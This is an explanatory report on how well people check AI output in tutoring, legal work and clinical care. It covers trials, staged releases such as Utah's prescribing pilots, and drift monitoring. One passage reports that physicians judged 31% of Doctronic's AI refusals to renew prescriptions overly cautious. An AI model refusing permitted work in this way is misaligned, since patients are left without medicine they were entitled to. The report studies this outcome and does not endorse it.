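*When LLMs Hallucinate* reports a randomised trial of mathematics feedback in which learners still improved when all of the feedback was wrong, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent more time on the feedback. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the errors. Constant errors are easier to notice than an occasional one among good answers, so this result is weak evidence that learners would catch the mistakes of a tutor that is usually right.

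Students also sometimes answer wrongly after an AI gives them correct advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations about quiz questions. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and in another 66 they followed correct guidance but still got the answer wrong. A school therefore cannot predict from an AI tutor's accuracy alone how much its pupils will benefit.

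Teachers could plant errors for pupils to practise finding. The software in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) did something similar. When a pupil gave a chatbot poor instructions, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, and it stopped once the instructions improved. A school that tries this should tell pupils afterwards which answers were false.

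### What checking costs a lawyer

Lawyers have the training to check an answer, but checking can take as long as doing the research themselves. They have to read every case the model cites, and if they want to know whether it missed a better one, they have to do the search it was supposed to spare them.

Summaries of depositions are also hard to check for omissions. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, and the transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. Suppose a summary makes 40 statements, each with a page reference, and checking one takes two minutes. The lawyer can check them all in 80 minutes, but this won't reveal what the summary left out. To find omissions, the lawyer has to read the whole transcript, which might take five hours, and could have written the summary while reading.

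Spot checks take less time but miss many errors. If two of the 40 statements are wrong and the lawyer checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one error is only 44%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, so lawyers may be least likely to check the statements that take longest to verify.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* presents a prototype meant to reduce this work. A language model first extracts the facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers. When a lawyer is choosing between two summaries, the prototype highlights the facts they share, the facts that only one contains and the facts that both omit. When a lawyer is correcting a single summary, the prototype marks missing facts and poorly supported statements, and the lawyer can click to open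 the passage in the transcript. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony contains only the amount, not the fact that the policy is for life insurance.

The prototype came with nine real transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines, but without a trial with lawyers, so nobody knows how much time it saves. If the model that extracts the facts misses an admission by the witness, the checklist will omit it too, and a lawyer who trusts the checklist won't look for it. The paper cites an earlier study in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust summaries more and edit them faster. Faster editing helps only if the experts still find the errors. A firm could test this by removing important facts from some summaries, then comparing how many its lawyers restore with and without the tool, and how long they take.

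### Comparing changes to the interface

Designers have tried several ways to make checking easier or more likely. Few studies measure effects on both decisions and time, so some of the time entries below are inferred from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | How it should help | Effect on decisions | Time for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that states doubt | Prompts the user to check | Learners accepted fewer wrong answers, but effects on learning were mixed | No significant change from a warning in one classroom |
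| Links to sources | Let the user check the evidence | May help with right answers and hurt with wrong ones | Reading each passage |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Gives the user a view to compare with it | Better than having no AI, but not clearly better than AI alone | About as long as working without AI |
| Ratings from other models | Direct attention to doubtful answers | Better diagnostic reasoning in one trial | Little, except when a low rating leads to a recheck |
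| Questions from the model | Supply missing facts | More accurate AI answers, with the effect on users' decisions unknown | About one extra exchange |

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but some disengaged, and the effects on learning were mixed. Learners can't tell which answers to check if the chatbot doubts all of them, so a system should express doubt only when its measured confidence is low. The study also tested shorter answers, which helped learners detect faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

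A general warning that an AI system can make mistakes seems to change how people use it, but not necessarily for the better. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo. Some pupils read that the tutor could make mistakes, and the rest were told only to read its messages carefully. The warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step against 0.75), but their error rate and time per step did not change significantly. The tutor never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether the warning helps pupils notice one.

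Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported CORA's answer. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one source supported its answer, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. A passage about the right disease can appear to prove an answer even if it doesn't.

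This pattern is worrying, but it doesn't prove that links cause over-reliance. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the sources more favorably. The study also had no group that saw answers without sources. A better experiment would randomly show right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that are only related, or no sources.

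Explanations have also done poorly at helping people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *AI Knows Best?*, written explanations increased over-reliance on AI, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

Doctors who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

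The software should keep the user's first answer out of the model's prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that what a clinician writes can make the model's recommendations better or worse, and a model that repeats a doctor's mistake doesn't help the doctor catch it.

**Ratings from other models.** The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three models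 from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot separate their effects. It may also overstate the benefit, because researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. If the models do make the same error, the light will be green. A hospital should therefore test the ratings on errors its own system has made.

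**Questions that draw out missing facts.** *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The others interviewed the user, using either the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history or questions the model chose. Each version then listed five possible diagnoses, and the list counted as accurate if it included the diagnosis a clinician had given the user. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. The standard questions and the model's own worked about equally well.

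This remedy addresses the first of the two losses in the Oxford experiment. Breda and colleagues did not measure what people decided to do, so the second loss might remain, and a patient may still pick the wrong item from a better list.

The questions also have to be easy to see. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes the development of a similar chatbot, during which only one of ten participants directly answered questions within long replies. Some thought the questions were rhetorical. The designers moved the questions into their own column and compared this version with an ordinary chatbot in a study of 130 people. Participants found the new version more helpful but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Conversations with the new version averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69 for the ordinary chatbot, and the increase came from questions about the cause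 of symptoms.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests checks a team could run on its transcripts, such as whether the model asks the key questions before giving advice and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

### Whether people should review less

If people often accept bad advice and reject good advice, letting the AI decide alone may be safer in some tasks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. In the study by Breda and colleagues, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

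The CORA results show that accuracy can fall when a person makes the final decision. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who saw its answers were right in 608 (82.6%). The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right.

In general, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if

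$$(1-a)\,r > a\,s.$$

As an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a reviewer corrects a third of its errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer changes fewer than about one in 300 right answers to wrong ones. Review also takes time that doctors could spend with patients.

Errors differ in how much harm they do, so accuracy alone can't determine whether physicians should have the final say. In the CORA study, their final say would have been worthwhile if the errors they avoided were on average more than about twice as harmful as the ones they introduced. The study used exam-style questions, so it can't settle this. In a real clinic, the doctor may also know something the model doesn't, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week.

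Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. When a lawyer signs a brief, the client and the court know who must answer for it. But a signature doesn't prevent errors if the person signing doesn't check, as in the New Mexico appeal. An institution that keeps review for accountability should give reviewers enough time and the right to reject an answer. Before removing review, it should decide who will compensate people harmed by errors.

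Skill loss is harder to assess. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones. They had presumably learned by reading many images themselves. If trainees mostly approve AI readings, a hospital may eventually have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong. Pupils who practised with an unrestricted AI tutor did worse on a later exam, which suggests that the danger is real, although a few practice sessions at school are very different from a medical career. Hospitals could have trainees read some cases without AI, which takes time but keeps the skill in use.

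Rare errors are the hardest for human reviewers to catch. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted for pupils and found five factual errors, or one in every 723 messages. They may have missed others, since few people stay alert through hundreds of messages without errors. The experiments with planted errors probably don't show how well people catch errors this rare, because 30% to 50% of the suggestions in them were wrong.

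A team can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by secretly adding known errors to their queue and removing them before they reach users. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, they are probably catching between 60% and 90% of errors like those. The team should also count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one. With both figures for each kind of message, the team can keep human review only where it prevents more harm than it causes, and spend the time saved on the riskiest cases.

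## Running trials, releasing in stages and monitoring

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. Use with real patients, pupils and clients exposes others, so a careful team introduces a new system in stages and checks at each stage for faults that the previous one could not reveal.

| Step | Who sees the answers | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Only the team, while staff work as usual | How the answers compare with what staff decided, and how fast they arrive |
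| Supervised use | Users, with an expert watching | Whether the system does anything dangerous with real people |
| Controlled trial | A randomly chosen group | Whether people do better with the system than without it |
| Wider release | More users, with less review at each stage | How often the rarer errors happen |
| Continued sampling | All users, with experts checking some answers | Whether performance has changed since release |

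To show that adapting a model helped, researchers have to compare the adapted system with the same model before adaptation. Most field studies instead compare it with no AI or with people, so a successful trial does not by itself show that the adaptation helped.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing, and makes the final decision either way. Penda built the tool on GPT-4o and put local guidelines and sample alerts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model.

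*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool. In early 2025 Penda randomly gave it to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the tool stored its alerts without showing them to anyone, so Penda could count how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. After a month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than colleagues who did not. Penda's staff judged the alerts generally good, so the problem was that clinicians weren't acting on them. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. Unresolved alerts then fell substantially.

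Live use also revealed a technical fault that testing had missed. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that alerts arrived too late to be useful because so many people were using the tool at once. Penda rewrote the software until it responded in under three seconds on average.

Independent physicians then rated 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

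The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimate probably changed direction because patients in the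 two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The group without AI included 585 of the 675 patients at one clinic but only 24 of the 353 at another.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. But those clinicians were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure. Ratings of notes are therefore a poor substitute for measuring patients' health. The trial may still have missed a modest benefit, because treatment rarely failed in either group. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

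Two other things could have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so any clinicians who moved from the AI group to the group without AI may have kept habits learned from the tool. In the earlier study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the alerts.

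The two studies also show that a small safety check is weak evidence of safety. Penda's staff had audited 100 cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In the trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The results aren't directly comparable, because the trial used a different version and red alerts are not typical advice. Still, a team that had relied on the audit would have been too confident. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool.

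Neither study isolates the effect of adaptation, because the comparison groups had no AI. Doing so would have required a third group that used GPT-4o without Penda's prompt and alert system.

### A diagnostic chatbot under live supervision

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a Boston clinic used it up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each conversation through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient seemed in danger, became distressed by the AI or asked to stop, or if the conversation might lead to clinical harm. The researchers paused the study after ten patients to check the transcripts and the supervision.

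The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke to patients three times, once to correct AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's own staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

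The diagnostic figures may be too high. In 52 of the 98 cases analysed, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and many of the clinicians who made those diagnoses had probably read AMIE's list first. The clinic also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people without a computer. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE helped patients. It also cannot show whether adaptation improved the results. Google adapted its general Gemini models with prompts and a fixed sequence of conversation stages, but nobody tested unadapted Gemini on the same patients.

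### Tutors in real classrooms

The best evidence on adaptation comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Some pupils practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor based on the same model, and the rest without AI. The tutor's prompt contained the solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

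| Group | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with teachers' hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The experiment isolates the effect of adaptation better than any other trial here, since both AI groups used the same model and differed mainly in the prompt. It cannot show which part of the prompt mattered. Many pupils asked the plain chatbot for the answer, but it also got about half the problems wrong, so both copying and wrong answers may have lowered the exam marks. Adapting the model prevented the harm, but pupils who used the tutor learned no more than those without AI. The study covers one school and an old model.

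A smaller trial tested LearnLM, the model Google trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools on the mathematics platform Eedi. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted and sent 76.4% of them unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. Pupils tutored this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial was exploratory, and the gain is uncertain because there were so few pupils.

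The trial doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because no group used a general Gemini model. It also tested LearnLM only when working with a tutor, so the result may not hold for a school that uses LearnLM alone.

### Law students with retrieval or reasoning

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues report a randomised trial in which more than 100 law students at two American universities worked on six legal tasks. The students used Vincent AI, a commercial tool that retrieves legal sources, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of their work. On the tasks where the productivity gains were statistically significant, Vincent raised productivity by about 38% to 115% and o1-preview by 34% to 140%.

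The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis more than Vincent did, but it introduced some hallucinations. Work done with Vincent, which retrieves legal sources, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. This is consistent with the view that retrieval may reduce invented sources, but the trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval because the two products also used different models, instructions and interfaces. Researchers could isolate it by giving two groups the same model and only one of them access to the legal database.

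The students worked on set tasks, without clients, opponents or deadlines that could lose someone their home if missed. Both tools have since changed. No trial of similar quality has measured whether clients in real cases did better.

### Utah's acne pilot and the arithmetic of staged release

Even a good trial is usually too small to reveal rare errors, so a team can release a system in stages and review fewer of its decisions as evidence builds up. Utah began such a release in October 2026, when it allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. It prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

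*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians find no serious error in $n$ cases. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

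$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%. After 500 such patients, it could still be about 0.6%, which would mean 300 serious errors if the service went on to treat 50,000 people. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the physicians would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

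The same formula gives the chance of missing a problem that occurs at a known rate. If one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients will receive a wrong one, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 will.

These limits hold only if reviewers notice every error and the system stays the same throughout. If reviewers notice two-thirds of errors, the limit after 500 patients with no recorded errors rises to about 0.9%. In the AMIE study, 100 conversations without a stop would normally give a limit of about 3%. But the researchers switched to a faster model after 50 patients, so each version had only 50 conversations, which gives a limit of about 6%.

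A team should decide before the release which problems will send the system back a stage. If a stage requires 100 patients without a serious error and a physician finds one with the 90th patient, the company will presumably fix it. The count should then restart, because the earlier patients used a different system.

The stages also differ in who bears the risk. Between patients 101 and 500, a patient may already have used the wrong cream by the time the physician reviews the prescription. This risk is easier to accept for acne than for a blood thinner because most skin irritation heals. Some acne treatments, however, are unsafe in pregnancy.

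Utah's contract with Nolla places some of the risk on the company. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month pilot and bars the company's terms of service from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla can change its safety plan only if all parties sign the change.

### What an earlier Utah pilot found

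Utah had started a similar pilot in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

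The rise from 91% to 97% is weak evidence of safety because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. It would be better for the second physician to also review some cases that the first had approved. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for the company, although the state has begun an independent review.

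Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but the new version would have a different error rate. The company should test it on old cases and have physicians approve its decisions again before they review only a sample.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This addresses the concern about patients at that stage, but not at later ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raises that objection, warning that designs like this make human review episodic instead of continuous.

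Physicians who check a sample will not see most individual errors, as Public Citizen says, but physicians who review every case can also miss rare errors. The more important question is whether the state has seen enough cases before it reduces review. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 cases were free of serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second stage as a 10% sample. If physicians check only 100 of those 1,000 patients and still find no serious errors in either stage, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%.

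### Monitoring for drift

A system that passed every stage can still get worse, a problem engineers call drift. The housing law may change, a clinic may start serving older patients, or the supplier may replace the model.

Few published designs for healthcare agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, include a way to detect drift. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 papers published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found drift detection missing from all but one (about 98%). Hospitals therefore have few examples to copy, though the figure doesn't show how many hospital products lack monitoring, because most prototypes never run long enough to drift.

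Random sampling is a slow way to detect drift. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, a model update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%, and a physician checks 20 randomly chosen prescriptions each week. The physician would have an 18% chance of finding a serious error in any one week. Finding the first would take five or six weeks on average, and by then the service would have made about 55 serious errors. Checking 100 prescriptions a week would raise the weekly chance to 63%.

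A team can find many problems sooner by watching for the changes that cause them.

| What changes | How to notice it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A law, guideline or syllabus | Make a named person responsible for checking each source | Replace the text, correct the affected test answers and rerun those cases |
| The users | Compare their ages, languages and questions with those in the test | Add cases for the new users and measure calibration again |
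| The model | Record the version with every answer, and use a fixed version if the supplier offers one | Rerun the whole test, including altered wordings, then run the new version silently |
| How staff respond | Count ignored alerts and rejected answers | Find out whether the advice or the response got worse |

Penda's count of unresolved red alerts is an example of the last row. Software can calculate it every day for every clinic, without waiting for an expert to read the records. A sudden rise might mean the alerts have become less sensible or busy clinicians have stopped reading them, so somebody still has to look at the cases to find out which.

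The wrong measure can make a harmful system look successful. In the Turkish experiment, a school that monitored only practice marks would have seen a large improvement with the plain chatbot while its pupils were learning less. Schools should occasionally test pupils without the tutor. A law firm that counts the invented citations its software catches should also have lawyers read some complete memos for omissions.

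Monitoring helps only if the team can act on it. The team should keep the previous version ready, decide who has the authority to switch the system off, and make sure staff can work without it for a day. It should also be able to trace which users received answers from a faulty version, so that it can warn them.

### Legal duties on testing and release

Approval rules are strictest in healthcare. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption does not cover advice meant for patients. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application. Utah's agreement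 with Nolla relaxes certain state rules, but federal law still applies.

In the European Union, an independent body usually has to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it is sold, and the manufacturer has to monitor it afterwards. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices, systems that mark pupils' work or decide admissions, and systems that help judges interpret the law. Suppliers have to test these systems, keep records, provide for human oversight and monitor the systems in use. Tools that help lawyers with research are not normally classed as high-risk. The duties for education and courts were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a team should check which date now applies to its product.

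In Great Britain, manufacturers have to register medical software with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Stricter rules on how they monitor their devices and report serious incidents took effect in June 2025. The National Health Service in England also has safety standards that require both the supplier and the organisation using the software to assess its hazards.

The United States and the United Kingdom generally don't require approval before a company releases an AI tutor or legal research tool, so schools and law firms have to decide for themselves whether the evidence is good enough.
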